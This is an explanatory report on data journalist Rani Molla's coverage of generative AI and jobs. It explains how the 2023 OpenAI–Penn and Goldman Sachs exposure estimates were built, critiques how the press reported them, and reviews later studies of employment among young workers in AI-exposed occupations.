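# Rani Molla's reporting on generative AI and the jobs it exposes

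## Who is Rani Molla, and what do estimates of jobs "exposed" to AI measure?

Rani Molla is a data journalist who has covered business and technology for more than a decade, often through charts. She worked as a visual journalist at The Wall Street Journal and wrote a data column for Bloomberg Gadfly, Bloomberg's commentary site, before the technology site Recode made her its first data editor in 2017. Her new editor told staff that for many business stories a simple chart does more than hundreds of words, according to Talking Biz News. She later wrote for Vox, where she focused on work. Roush (2024), in *Molla, formerly of Vox, hired by Sherwood*, mentions her coverage of the failed return to the office, the barista-led union at Starbucks, and burnout that outlasted the worst of the pandemic.

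Sherwood News, an outlet owned by the retail trading platform Robinhood, hired Molla in early 2024. Its editor-in-chief, Joshua Topolsky, described its content as editorially independent in Axios' *Robinhood launches site for new media arm* (2024). Her Sherwood author page lists her beat as the intersection of technology and culture and adds, "She also makes charts." Sherwood laid her off in June 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *Molla among the Sherwood layoffs*. Days later, news came that Sherwood would end its website and continue through newsletters and the Robinhood app, as Roush (2026) reported in *Sherwood News is ending its website*.

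Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, became a regular subject for reporters who cover work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The press widely reported two estimates from March 2023 of how much work the technology might affect. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that about 80% of US workers were in jobs where AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. Researchers at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could affect the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. Both are estimates of exposure, which is the extent to which AI could do or speed up the tasks of an occupation, and not forecasts of layoffs.

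A job consists of many tasks, and AI may be good at some of them and useless at others, so a large number of exposed tasks does not mean an equal number of exposed jobs. Exposure also does not determine what happens to the worker. Economists call it automation when AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation when it helps the worker do the task faster or better. If AI lets a translator finish a document in half the time, her exposure score is the same whether she translates twice as many documents or her agency lets half its translators go.

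### How "GPTs are GPTs" scores a job

In the title of the OpenAI and Pennsylvania study *GPTs are GPTs*, the first "GPT" stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT, and the second for general-purpose technology, economists' term for a technology such as the steam engine. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether these models are such a technology, so they needed to measure how widely LLMs could matter across the economy.

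The researchers started with O*NET, a database sponsored by the US government that describes what people in each occupation do. The version they used lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. It also lists 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", which several occupations can share, and this overlap later caused problems. For example, the activity of carrying out financial transactions covers both a casino cashier cashing checks at a window and an online merchant e-mailing a confirmation.

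For each item the rater had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful model. Would the model cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice? The instructions described a model that could take in about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing about the past year. (Both restrictions date the exercise; current models have neither.) The rater then chose a label:

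- **E0**, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1**, direct exposure: the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, saves at least half the time.
- **E2**, exposure through added software: the model alone would not do it, but software built on top of the model could.

A further label covered tasks that need image capabilities, and the researchers merged it with E2 for the analysis.

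Some of the sample answers explain the labels better than the definitions do. Repairing processing equipment is E0 because it requires manual work. Translating a text is E1. Prescribing antihistamines is E2 because a model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide. Negotiating a contract is also E2, on the reasoning that each side could write down its position and let a model resolve the dispute, if many people agreed to work that way. This standard is generous, and because the instructions asked whether such software was "easy to imagine", an E2 label depends partly on what the rater could imagine in early 2023.

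Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they picked it because raters could understand it easily. They set it fairly high partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

Humans and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did the labeling. The human raters were the authors, who labeled the plainly physical activities and a large sample of others, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They labeled the work activities but only some of the individual tasks, while GPT-4 labeled every pairing of task and occupation.

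People and GPT-4 each gave the E1 label, for direct exposure, to roughly 15% of tasks, so they had similar views of how much ChatGPT could do by itself. But they often disagreed about which tasks those were. They agreed on the label about 81% of the time, while two raters who each gave it to 15% of tasks at random would agree about three times in four, mostly on which tasks to leave out. The correlation between people's labels and GPT-4's was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when the count included tasks that would need extra software.

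The researchers used the labels to compute three scores for each occupation. Alpha, the narrowest, counts only E1 tasks. Beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, because building and adopting the extra software takes further investment. Zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks in full, as an upper bound.

A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an alpha of 2/10, or 0.2. Its beta is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.4, and its zeta is (2 + 4)/10, or 0.6. For each score, the last column of the table gives the study's estimate of how many US workers are in jobs that reach at least 0.5.

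| Score | Formula | The ten-task job | Workers in jobs at or past half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 20% | 3% (human raters) |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 40% | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 60% | up to 49% (human raters) |

This job scores above one half only under zeta. The rows use the same job and labels, and differ only in how much credit the analyst gives to software that might not exist yet.

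The famous figures, 80% of workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% with at least half, are both based on beta. The usual wording is slightly misleading because beta is a weighted score, not a count of tasks. A job whose tasks are all E2 scores 50% on beta, even though ChatGPT speeds up none of them directly. A job with ten tasks needs only one E1 or two E2s to reach 10%, so it is not surprising that four in five workers meet that threshold.

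The gap between 3% and 49% is more informative than either figure alone, and E2 accounts for nearly all of it. *GPTs are GPTs*, as published in *Science* in 2024, found a similar gap. It estimated that a general LLM with a simple interface could affect more than half of the tasks in only 1.8% of jobs. The share rose to just over 46% when the estimate included added software that already existed or was likely to be developed.

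### Which jobs score high, and what the scores leave out

Human raters gave interpreters, survey researchers, writers and public relations specialists some of the highest exposure scores. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and athletes, had no exposed tasks on any measure. Exposure generally rose with pay. Human raters' scores on beta averaged 0.47 for jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree and 0.10 for jobs that require no formal credential. GPT-4 gave reporters and journalists 100% on zeta, which puts Molla's own occupation among the most exposed on that measure.

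Some of the results are odd. Barbers, for example, came out with fairly high exposure. Eloundou and colleagues attribute this to ignoring how important each task is to the job, so cutting hair counts no more than the tasks around it.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Their human raters knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to when they labeled it, so the casino cashier and the online merchant got the same label for the activity they share. GPT-4's answers shifted with the wording of the instructions, and the researchers had adjusted that wording to bring its labels closer to a sample of human ones, so some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters results from that adjustment. They concede that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks is a poor description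 of how people do their jobs. The data cover only the United States and largely miss the self-employed. The scores don't account for whether employers will adopt the tools, what the tools will cost or what regulators will permit.

The paper discloses OpenAI's part in the study but doesn't include it in that list of weaknesses. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the hired raters came from its alignment work (the effort to make models behave as intended), and the other rater was an OpenAI product. A company that sells LLMs benefits if they look useful to everyone. Still, a company trying to promote its product would probably not choose a figure as low as 3%. If optimism did affect the results, it most likely did so in E2, where raters were judging imagined software.

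Even careful outlets tend to report "could halve the time" as "could do the job". Tech Brew reported the *Science* figures as the share of jobs in which AI could perform more than half the tasks. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where co-author Daniel Rock teaches, described interpreters, poets and proofreaders as the people whose functions LLMs were most likely to perform. The mistake is somewhat understandable, because when the researchers checked their own labels, they found that the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But they also warn that a high score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks, and in *Science* they doubted that anyone could determine in advance whether LLMs would augment a job or automate it.

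### Goldman Sachs's route to 300 million

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a report published on 26 March 2023 by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, is mainly about productivity, and the jobs figure that made the news is a step toward its productivity estimate. The economists also began with O*NET, but they used its list of 39 general work activities instead of its thousands of tasks. After reviewing earlier research, they classed 13 of the 39 as open to automation by generative AI, including getting information, analyzing data, scheduling and administrative work.

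O*NET also rates how difficult each activity is in a given occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The economists assumed AI could manage activities rated up to 4. For "getting information", level 2 is following a standard blueprint, level 4 is reviewing a budget and level 6 is studying international tax laws. They then averaged over each occupation's essential tasks, weighted by importance and complexity, to estimate the share of its workload that AI could take over. They assumed AI could not automate jobs that are largely outdoor or physical.

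On these assumptions, about two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to some degree, and AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work in most of those. Weighted by the number of people in each occupation, the exposed work comes to about a quarter of all work in the United States, and a similar calculation for the euro area gives a similar result. The share is highest in office and administrative support, at 46%, followed by legal work at 44%, while in construction it is 6%.

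The two studies differ on programmers. Goldman puts exposure at 29% for computer and mathematical occupations, barely above the 28% for farming, fishing and forestry. Eloundou and colleagues found that programming was among the skills most strongly associated with exposure. The results probably differ because Goldman's 13 activities are so general and its limit on task difficulty excludes much of what experts do.

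The researcher Andy Matuschak questioned that ceiling in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, noting that O*NET puts "getting information" at level 5.35 for a market research analyst. If the method treats everything above 4 as out of reach, it leaves out the simpler lookups that must make up a good part of the analyst's day, and a large team might shrink to a small one without the change showing up in the estimate. He was not certain that the weighting works this way, and the report's description leaves room for doubt.

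The economists tested this assumption. With a ceiling of 2, the exposed share of US work drops from 25% to 14%, and with a ceiling of 6 it rises only to 27%. Adding robots that can do physical tasks raises it to 35%. In this model, a much cleverer chatbot makes little difference because it still couldn't do physical jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues extended their estimate to the whole world by adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. The result was 18% of work worldwide, which they expressed as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. They do not explain the conversion, but if 300 million is 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion full-time jobs.

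The figure counts "equivalent" full-time jobs, so it measures an amount of work spread over a far larger number of people. Four office workers who could each pass a quarter of their workload to AI count as one full-time job, though all four might keep their jobs.

The report separately estimates how many jobs AI would replace, and that number is much smaller. Only for illustration, the economists assumed that AI would replace a job if at least half of its weighted tasks were exposed, complement it at 10 to 49%, and not affect it below that. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of US employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The replaced jobs are concentrated in certain occupations. Matuschak read the report's chart as showing that AI would replace about 40% of legal jobs and 35% of office and administrative jobs. But the report gives no evidence that employers start to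 eliminate a job once half of it is exposed. Goldman's 7% and the 19% from *GPTs are GPTs* both use a 50% threshold, but Goldman applies it to the share of a job's workload that AI could take over, while *GPTs are GPTs* applies it to a weighted score for tasks that AI could speed up.

In the bank's main scenario, most of the displaced 7% find new work in positions only slightly less productive than their old ones. Annual US productivity growth is about 1.5 percentage points higher for a decade, starting once roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology. To support this optimism, the economists cite an estimate that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They also cite research finding that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created openings for them, and they accept that generative AI could reduce demand for labor in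 the near term. They left these effects out of Goldman's baseline economic forecasts because they considered them too uncertain.

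## What did Molla tell readers about AI and jobs, and with what caveats?

In the summer of 2023, a few months after the two estimates came out, Molla wrote two articles for Vox about AI and hiring. One follows software engineers trying to recast themselves as AI specialists, and the other looks at companies appointing a "head of AI". She doesn't mention the OpenAI and Pennsylvania paper or the Goldman Sachs figure in either article, and it is unclear whether she cited an exposure study elsewhere. Readers learned much more about who wanted AI skills and what those skills paid than about whose work AI could do.

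AI was a small part of her beat at the time. Eight of the ten latest articles on her Vox author page, *Rani Molla*, that summer covered other subjects, such as strikes, Airbnb and the housing shortage, a law protecting pregnant workers, and why nobody should schedule meetings after 4 pm. At Sherwood, other reporters wrote about AI and layoffs. Hyunsoo Rim (2026) wrote the outlet's June 2026 story *AI was the top reason cited for US job cuts*. An article by Molla from the same month is about Tesla's growing stock of Cybercabs, which were not yet carrying passengers.

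### Engineers who wanted to become AI specialists

Molla's *Scared tech workers are scrambling to reinvent themselves as AI experts* (June 2023) begins with tech workers facing layoffs, stagnant pay and less demand for their skills than in the previous decade. Companies and investors were cutting back almost everywhere in tech except AI, so people in related jobs tried to move into AI work.

Molla's main example is Zac Brown, a 28-year-old software engineer who was used to companies competing for him. When he looked for work in 2022, companies seemed less interested, and he concluded that he should have put the AI work from his earlier jobs on his resume. "This is a rough time to be a regular software engineer," he told her. By the time the article appeared, he had stopped looking and founded an AI startup.

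Molla supports the story with figures from five companies:

| Company | Its business | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Salary.com | Salary information | Employers sought AI-related skills in 1.1 million job postings in the year to May 31, 2023, more than twice as many as a year earlier |
| Payscale | Compensation software | People with AI skills earn 27% more on average than typical tech workers |
| Levels.fyi | Career comparisons and help with negotiating offers | Median annual pay in May was $243,500 for AI engineers and $166,750 for other engineers |
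| Comprehensive.io | Pay tracking at more than 3,000 tech companies | Pay rose 4% in 2023 for senior software engineers who specialize in AI and machine learning, and stayed flat for senior software engineers overall |
| A.Team | Matching teams of tech workers with clients | 30% of new business in the pipeline over the last month was AI-related, a fivefold jump |

The premium was 46% in the Levels.fyi medians, well above Payscale's 27%. Levels.fyi compared AI engineers with other engineers, while Payscale's group was anyone in tech with AI skills, presumably including many people who don't build AI systems for a living. A reader who added a short course to a resume should have expected the smaller premium at best. The article doesn't say whether either company compared workers with the same experience or employer, so part of the pay gap may come from AI specialists being more senior or working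 at richer firms.

The 1.1 million figure is harder to interpret. It counts advertisements that asked for AI-related skills, but the article doesn't define those skills. A posting for a machine learning engineer and one for a marketer who can use ChatGPT might both count. The article also gives no total for all postings, so readers can't work out what share asked for AI skills, and not every posting leads to a hire. The doubling still suggests that employers' interest rose quickly.

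All five companies sell something to employers who are hiring or to workers who want better pay, so a frantic market for AI talent is good for their business. Molla disclosed what each company does, and noted that Levels.fyi, whose co-founder Zuhayeer Musa called the market "kind of a bonanza", also helps candidates negotiate their offers. The pay figures are probably a fair rough picture, because three companies using different data all found AI specialists doing better. The A.Team number deserves more suspicion because it covers one month of one firm's own sales prospects, and a fivefold jump to 30% implies a starting share of only about 6%.

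The eight people Molla quoted by name have similar interests. Brown had his AI startup, Nicole Hedley ran a consultancy specializing in generative AI, Alexander Whedon was a freelance AI engineer, Eddiana Rosen was a technical recruiter, and Musa had Levels.fyi. The other three were employees teaching themselves about AI. Molla quoted no labor economist and nobody who had retrained and still couldn't find work. Her sources are reasonable for an article about how people were trying to switch careers, but they are a poor sample for judging whether the switch usually succeeds.

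Several of her sources expected AI to change their work more than to take it away. Taylor, a 41-year-old software developer in North Carolina, planned to moonlight at a friend's AI startup to get better at his existing job. He thought AI would soon become part of ordinary software development, and he expected what he learned to help him either in his current job or in finding the next one. Eric Lamy, a product manager, was studying AI governance because he expected his employer to need it, although the job didn't yet exist there. Nitin Pathak, a data scientist at Microsoft, said a six-month course at Berkeley had helped him see which models suited which business situations, and that he didn't want to be obsolete. Taylor and Pathak were describing AI as an aid to their work, but with some fear that it would displace them.

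Molla's caveats are mostly about whether retraining works. She wrote that learning on the job isn't always easy when tech companies are laying people off and can simply hire someone who already has the skills. Brown thought boot camps and online courses were a fair introduction but that the best training came from working on AI systems and making mistakes. Hedley had studied machine learning for her degree and still struggled to keep up. Molla also warned that fluency in AI doesn't make a career "bulletproof", and her example was Whedon, whom Meta had laid off earlier that year despite his specialty. (He said he now earned more as a freelancer, which softens the warning.)

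### "Already, tech workers are losing jobs to AI"

The June article has two sentences in Molla's own voice about AI's wider effect on employment. She first cautioned that how prevalent AI becomes will depend largely on how profitable its business uses are. She then wrote, without qualification, "Already, tech workers are losing jobs to AI". This is the article's strongest claim about job loss, and she gave no number, example or named source for it.

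Nothing else in the article directly supports this claim. Brown had trouble finding work because employers had become less interested in ordinary engineers. Whedon lost his job at Meta even though he was the kind of specialist the article calls the new "it" girl of Silicon Valley. According to Musa, big companies were rescinding offers to other candidates while recruiting AI talent from universities. An engineer can lose a job because of that shift in spending without any AI doing her work. If Molla meant only that companies were moving money from other teams to AI teams, her reporting supports the claim. But the sentence goes on to describe workers who would rather pivot to lucrative AI jobs than have AI replace them, so most readers would take it to mean that AI was displacing workers.

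When Molla wrote, there was some evidence that workers were losing jobs to AI, or at least that employers were blaming AI for cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs in the United States, attributed nearly 4,000 cuts to AI in May 2023, the month before her article. TechTarget used that figure to argue that AI was already replacing jobs. But the number was small. Rim put AI's share of all announced US cuts in 2023 at 0.6%, and reported that the roughly 54,800 cuts attributed to AI in 2025 were about 13 times the 2023 total. That makes the 2023 total about 4,200, nearly all of it from May. Challenger's count also relies on the reasons employers give, and an employer may prefer to cite AI rather than weak sales.

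Molla would have been more exact if she had written that some employers had begun to cite AI when they cut jobs. The exposure studies couldn't have settled the point either, since even a high score for programmers would not have shown whether anyone had been fired.

### Heads of AI

Molla's July article, *The hottest new job is "head of AI" and nobody knows what they do*, is about the top end of the labor market. Its subheading, as given on her author page, is "America's biggest companies are hiring AI leadership as fast as they can." Her estimate of how many large companies already had dedicated AI leaders came from Fawad Bajwa of Russell Reynolds Associates, an executive search firm. Such firms earn fees by filling senior posts, so they benefit when companies create more of them. The estimate doesn't measure what those executives achieve or what happens to the jobs of the people below them.

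The headline's joke about the title has some basis in the reporting. Conor Grennan, a dean at New York University's business school, had recently also become its head of generative AI. In a passage the school reprinted in *Dean of Students Conor Grennan interview*, Molla wrote that he saw the role as more of an initiative, like that of a chief learning officer or chief productivity officer. His job was to persuade people at the school, from students to administrators, and the recruiters who dealt with it, that AI could help them work faster and better. This is another account of augmentation, and it comes from someone with a professional reason to promote it.

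This article also has her most careful statement about the future. She told readers that the size and speed of the disruption were uncertain and that its effects would take years. Both estimates came with similar caveats. Her statement is somewhat at odds with the unqualified sentence from June, but both can be true, since a few thousand people may lose their jobs at once while the effect on the wider economy takes a decade to appear. Still, a reader who saw only the June article would have come away more alarmed, and that article had less evidence on the point.

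### How other outlets worded the estimates

By leaving out Goldman Sachs' 300 million figure, Molla avoided the most common mistake in that year's coverage, which was to treat exposure to AI as job loss. Goldman's figure measured exposed work, but Digital Trends' *ChatGPT could threaten 300 million jobs around the world* cited it as the number of full-time jobs, up to 300 million, that "could be lost".

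Digital Trends then made a similar mistake with the figures for the United States and Europe. It reported that two-thirds of all work would face some automation and that AI could handle up to a quarter of all jobs entirely. In Goldman's report, two-thirds is the share of occupations with any exposure, and a quarter is the share of work, not jobs, that AI could handle. The article's figure for jobs replaced entirely is more than three times the 7% of US employment that the bank gave as an illustration. A few paragraphs later the writer correctly noted that AI would only partly affect many jobs and might complement them, but the headline and opening had already given the opposite impression.

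Other outlets used a safer verb, "affect." Chicago Booth's *Digital workers* reported that advances in generative AI could "affect" approximately 300 million jobs, and Quartz used the same verb for the OpenAI and Pennsylvania paper's figures of 80% and 19%. "Affect" is hard to get wrong, but readers can't tell from it whether AI might speed up their work or eliminate their jobs. It also leaves out the paper's test, which was whether a model could halve the time a task takes.

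Unlike Molla in the June article, Quartz asked an economist, Simon Johnson of MIT. He said AI might displace many white-collar workers and might also create new jobs, and that the real question was who could learn new skills quickly enough. He compared it to the decades since the 1980s, when data entry and other clerical work shrank while web design and online marketing grew, with many of the new jobs going to younger and better-educated people. The engineers in Molla's article were, in effect, trying to learn quickly enough, and Johnson's account makes it clearer that some people won't manage to.

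Marketplace's *AI on the Job* (July 20, 2023) distinguished between jobs exposed to automation and jobs lost to it. It reported that AI could "expose about 300 million jobs to automation", but omitted Goldman's qualification that these were full-time equivalents. Most of the segment is about AI helping people do their jobs. Joe Gibson, a lawyer in Maryland, found that an AI tool called CoCounsel made him faster and better at his job, but he said you can't put it on autopilot or trust it entirely.

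Marketplace also made an unqualified claim. It opened by telling listeners that AI was already embedded in some careers, "but not because it's replacing humans". Molla had written nearly the opposite a few weeks earlier, with about as little evidence. Two of the segment's three interviewees sold AI products or services. One was the chief executive of the company that makes CoCounsel, who expected every professional to have an AI assistant within five years. The other was a marketing entrepreneur who saw money to be made in building such assistants. Both would naturally prefer to talk about assistants, just as Molla's sources had reasons to talk up a scramble for AI skills. In both cases, the choice of interviewees probably influenced the story more than any employment data did.

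People who repeated Molla's figures sometimes left out their sources. Jonathan Low, who reposted her June article on his blog as *Why Worried Tech Workers Rebranding Themselves As "AI Experts"* (2023), cited the 1.1 million postings in his introductory summary without saying that the number came from Salary.com. He also combined separate remarks by Brown into one quotation. Her full text followed, but anyone who read only the summary could have taken a salary site's count for an established fact about the labor market.

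In May 2024, The Christian Science Monitor's *AI may take away jobs* looked back at the "scary" forecasts of 2023, including one that AI would "replace 300 million full-time jobs worldwide over time", and found that AI's impact on the US economy had so far been far more limited. Goldman had not predicted that AI would replace those jobs, and its economists did not expect the productivity gains to begin until the technology had spread widely. Coverage in 2023 that reported exposed work as lost jobs made Goldman's estimate sound more frightening than it was, and also made it look wrong a year later.

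## What has happened since to the jobs rated as exposed?

Exposure has been a poor predictor of job loss, though somewhat better at predicting who has trouble getting a first job. In US payroll data, total employment in the occupations that *GPTs are GPTs* rates as most exposed has grown since ChatGPT came out, slightly more slowly than overall employment. Employment has fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Researchers in several countries have found similar declines, but they disagree about how much AI contributed.

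### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted the workers' occupations into fifths by beta, the weighted exposure score from 2023. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for changes at each firm, so a company cutting back on all workers could not produce the gap by itself.

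Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), revised in August 2026, extends the records to June 2026. Its headline figure, a 19% shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, comes from a simpler calculation. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of young workers fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest.

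The calculation that gives 19% gives 15% for July 2025, so the gap did widen, but the 16% comes from a different calculation and can't be compared directly with the 19%. The firm-adjusted estimate also became less reliable after the economists improved the way they match job titles to occupations. It still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation, as they acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

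The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they fired people. After 2022 young workers left their jobs less often, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, but it excludes bonuses and equity, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

The strongest sign that AI played a part in the fall in young workers' employment is that the fall varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. There was no comparable fall where people mostly use Claude as an aid. Rising interest rates or a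 few years of poor schooling would not obviously produce that pattern.

Two of the economists' checks weaken the result. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the top and bottom fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. The job market for graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at exactly what colleges teach, in which case the comparison removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations.

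The other check uses the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in the survey was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. So the decline is probably real in white-collar industries, but these results don't support applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

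### Trouble that started before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT and its successors caused the damage, it should have started after November 2022. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that it started earlier. Their paper first appeared in January 2026, and they revised it in October. (Frank has an affiliation with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI not getting the blame.)

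Researchers used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. That risk is normally 20 to 80% lower in exposed fields such as computing than in construction and other less exposed work. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters of 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. After ChatGPT's launch, the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off.

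The shrinking advantage closely follows the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which started rising eight months before ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT seems to have had a large effect when Frank and colleagues leave out the rate, but once they account for it, exposure to AI after the launch explains almost nothing more. Any study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effect therefore risks attributing to AI changes caused by higher interest rates.

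The Stanford data show the same early decline, but it doesn't explain everything that followed. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to others. They then fell roughly another 17 points, and kept falling after interest rates had stabilized and come down. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap is 18 points. That adjustment isn't conclusive, because the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods.

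The two papers also mostly cover different people. Many new graduates can't claim unemployment benefits, so the insurance records miss much of the group whose employment fell in the payroll data. To include them, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. This result is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation, since it concerns the relevant age group. But a slump can begin for one reason and continue for another, and the LinkedIn data cover job starts only through December 2024, before the further widening in the payroll records.

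Remote work may also help explain the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dated the fall to about six months before ChatGPT and said he suspected remote work. OPB also described a New York Fed analysis that found companies less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. In the ADP records, the gap remains after adjusting for remote work, but another team using online profiles and job postings found that the adjustment removed much of it.

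### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure scores can't show whether an employer uses AI, but researchers can ask workers. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They chose 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and journalists, and compared people who had started using chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after the tools arrived.

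By December 2024 the two groups' earnings and hours had not diverged. The estimates center on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2%, even among daily users and people who reported large gains in productivity. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, bought the tools and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output.

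Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report similar results for France. Permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

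These findings sound as if they contradict each other, but the three main studies measured different things:

| Study | Workers | Outcome | Comparison | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll employees, by age | Employment | More and less exposed occupations | June 2026 |
| Frank and colleagues | US benefit claimants, all ages | Risk of claiming benefits | More and less exposed occupations | October 2025 |
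| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 exposed occupations | Earnings and hours | Chatbot adopters and non-adopters | December 2024 |

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their employment can drop sharply without noticeably changing the average for all ages. Studies that track the earnings of existing employees miss graduates who can't find work, and those graduates often don't qualify for unemployment benefits.

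If AI is replacing junior staff, the firms that use it should be cutting junior hiring most, but in Denmark they weren't. AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring, or it may also affect firms that haven't adopted it, because they expect to need fewer juniors soon or are losing business to competitors that use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the reasons that comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead. An experiment that Frank and colleagues cite is some evidence against anticipation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

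### Measuring what AI is used for

The payroll, unemployment and Danish studies relied on exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, which describe what a model could do in early 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which combines those ratings with records of how people use Claude. A task counts as covered if it was rated feasible in 2023 and people use Claude for it enough at work. Use that only assists a person counts half as much as fully automated use. Anthropic then averages the task scores in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

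For computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory handle or speed up 94% of the tasks, and Claude covered 33%. The gap is partly due to slow adoption, caused by legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the work. It is also partly due to the measure, which counts only Claude and counts tasks at half weight when people use it as an aid. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and about 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

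Anthropic found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no coverage had not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release. A relative rise of less than about one percentage point might not have shown up in the survey. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Some young people may instead have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

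OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, April 2026) goes further and calls exposure alone "too blunt" to predict which jobs face disruption soon. This is notable because OpenAI researchers co-wrote the 2023 ratings. The framework also considers whether a job needs a human for physical, legal or personal reasons. Court reporters, for example, score very high on exposure, but in most US jurisdictions a person must certify the transcript. It also considers whether customers would buy much more of the service if it became cheaper, in which case employment could hold up or grow.

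The result is four groups of occupations, with these shares of US jobs:

- 18% are at higher risk of automation in the short term.
- 24% will reorganize, with people still necessary but perhaps fewer of them.
- 12% could grow because of AI.
- 46% will probably change less for now.

The logic is sensible, but the numbers are rough because they rely on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 to judge whether each job needs a human and estimate how demand would respond to a 10% price cut. As a check, Richmond reports that people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group, but that doesn't yet show whether employers there are cutting staff. A single label per occupation also hides differences by age. GPT-5.4 rated demand for software developers among the most responsive to price, which favors growth. Yet in the ADP records, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped nearly 20%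 from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while employment in older age groups grew.

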